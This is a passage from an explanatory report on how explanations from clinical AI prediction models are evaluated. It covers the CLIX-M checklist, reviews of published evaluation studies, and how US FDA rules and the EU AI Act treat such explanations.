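| 7. Consistency | Whether they change with the settings or method | Agreement on the top inputs and on whether each raises or lowers the risk |
| 8. Robustness | How the tool combines explanation methods, if it uses several | None |
| 9. Causal validity | Whether they can identify causes | Comparison with known causes |
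| 10. Narrative reasoning | How they relate to the patient's course over time | None |
| 11. Bias and fairness | Whether inputs such as age or race have too much influence | Fairness scores for different groups |
| 12. Troubleshooting | How the main inputs differ between right and wrong predictions | Frequencies, averages and standard deviations |
| 13. Interpretation | What the findings mean in light of earlier research | None |
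| 14. Limitations | Where the explanations fall short | None |

Brankovic and colleagues advise against adding up the three clinical ratings, except to give a general impression, because each one measures something different. They also accept that the clinical items may not matter if the only aim is to find a model's faults.

No item on the checklist requires a removal test. "Correctness" differs from faithfulness because it compares an explanation with a known answer, such as the clinical cause of a patient's deterioration. Rationale B would probably score higher on it for the Saturday patient. The checklist also has no item on whether clinicians follow right predictions and reject wrong ones, so an evaluator who uses it should add a test of this as well as a removal test.

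Brankovic and colleagues recommend showing clinicians only highly relevant inputs that they can act on, but this could hide a fault. Weekend admission meets neither condition, so the physician would not see the main reason for the 0.80. The developers might still find the fault through the item on bias, but only if they checked whether the day of admission had too much influence.

The checklist is based on interviews and published research, and no prospective study has yet shown that using it improves explanations or makes care safer. Brankovic and colleagues call it provisional and plan to refine it through a Delphi process, in which experts answer rounds of questions until they reach a consensus. They expect trials at several institutions later. The EQUATOR Network, which keeps a library of reporting guidelines, has listed the checklist since June 2025, but this does not mean the checklist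 has been validated.

Researchers can also claim to follow the CLIX-M checklist without applying its measures. Rotbei and colleagues write that clinicians reviewed their blood-sugar model and confirmed that its patterns were real clinical relationships, but they report no ratings from the review. They also cite "simulatability" and "reproducibility" as CLIX-M requirements, although neither is among its 14 items.

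Two broader guidelines cover explanations only indirectly. DECIDE-AI, which is for early trials of AI in live care, requires researchers to describe how the system presents its output and to report when and why users disagreed with it. TRIPOD+AI covers the development and validation of prediction models, but Brankovic and colleagues consider its guidance on evaluating explanations and using them in practice insufficient.

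### How studies evaluate explanations in practice

Few published studies come close to completing all five steps. Gambetti and colleagues found 31 studies in which clinicians or other users evaluated explanations from clinical tools. Sixteen used surveys, and most of the others used interviews or asked participants to think aloud. The median study had about 16 participants, and only nine had 30 or more. Participants' views of the explanations were positive in 20 studies, neutral in 11 and negative in none.

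These counts describe opinions and can hide worse performance. In one of the "neutral" studies, on neurological disorders, clinicians who found the system more explainable tended to perform worse. Chanda and colleagues' melanoma study counts as positive, although the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. In one radiology study that did include a poorly performing model, radiologists learned false lessons from the model when it gave no explanations, and adding explanations reduced this effect. Most opinion surveys could not have detected this benefit.

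Abbas and colleagues reviewed 62 studies, partly to see what researchers measured.

| What the studies did | Number of 62 |
|---|---|
| Involved clinicians | 18 |
| Measured faithfulness | 16 |
| Measured consistency | 10 |
| Scored clinicians' trust or agreement | 9 |
| Measured overlap on images | 6 |

The figure for trust is uncertain because Abbas and colleagues give it elsewhere in the article as 22.5%, which would be 14 studies. The figures are probably also too high for the field as a whole, because the review excluded studies with low quality scores, and studies earned points for testing faithfulness and for involving clinicians.

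Abbas and colleagues also report that trust scores were 12 to 18 percentage points higher in studies with accurate models and highly faithful explanations than in studies that did not measure their explanations. This is weak evidence that faithfulness raises trust, because few of the studies scored trust and they tested different tools. The review's sounder practical advice is to always report a measure of faithfulness together with a measure of either workload or whether trust matches the model's reliability.

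### What US and EU law require

US law does not require a rationale for every clinical model, but providing one can keep software outside medical-device regulation. A law enacted in December 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. One condition, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), is that the software must let clinicians "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. The exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images. The FDA's current guidance, which replaced a version from 6 January on 29 January 2026, is not binding, but the condition is part of the law.

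Displaying reasons may not be enough for the intensive-care model. According to the National Law Review, the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether clinicians can review the basis for a prediction. The condition that they can review it doesn't mention testing whether the displayed reasons drove the prediction, so a physician could carefully review reasons that didn't.

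The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside body's approval. Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance and override the system. Neither article prescribes a type of explanation or a minimum faithfulness score.

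These duties do not apply yet. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The amendment also provides for the European Commission to limit some of the AI Act's requirements where product law already gives equal protection, so the duties for medical devices could still change.

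Article 86 gives patients a separate right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. This right covers the stand-alone uses listed in the Act, including emergency patient triage, but does not cover a system merely because it is a medical device.
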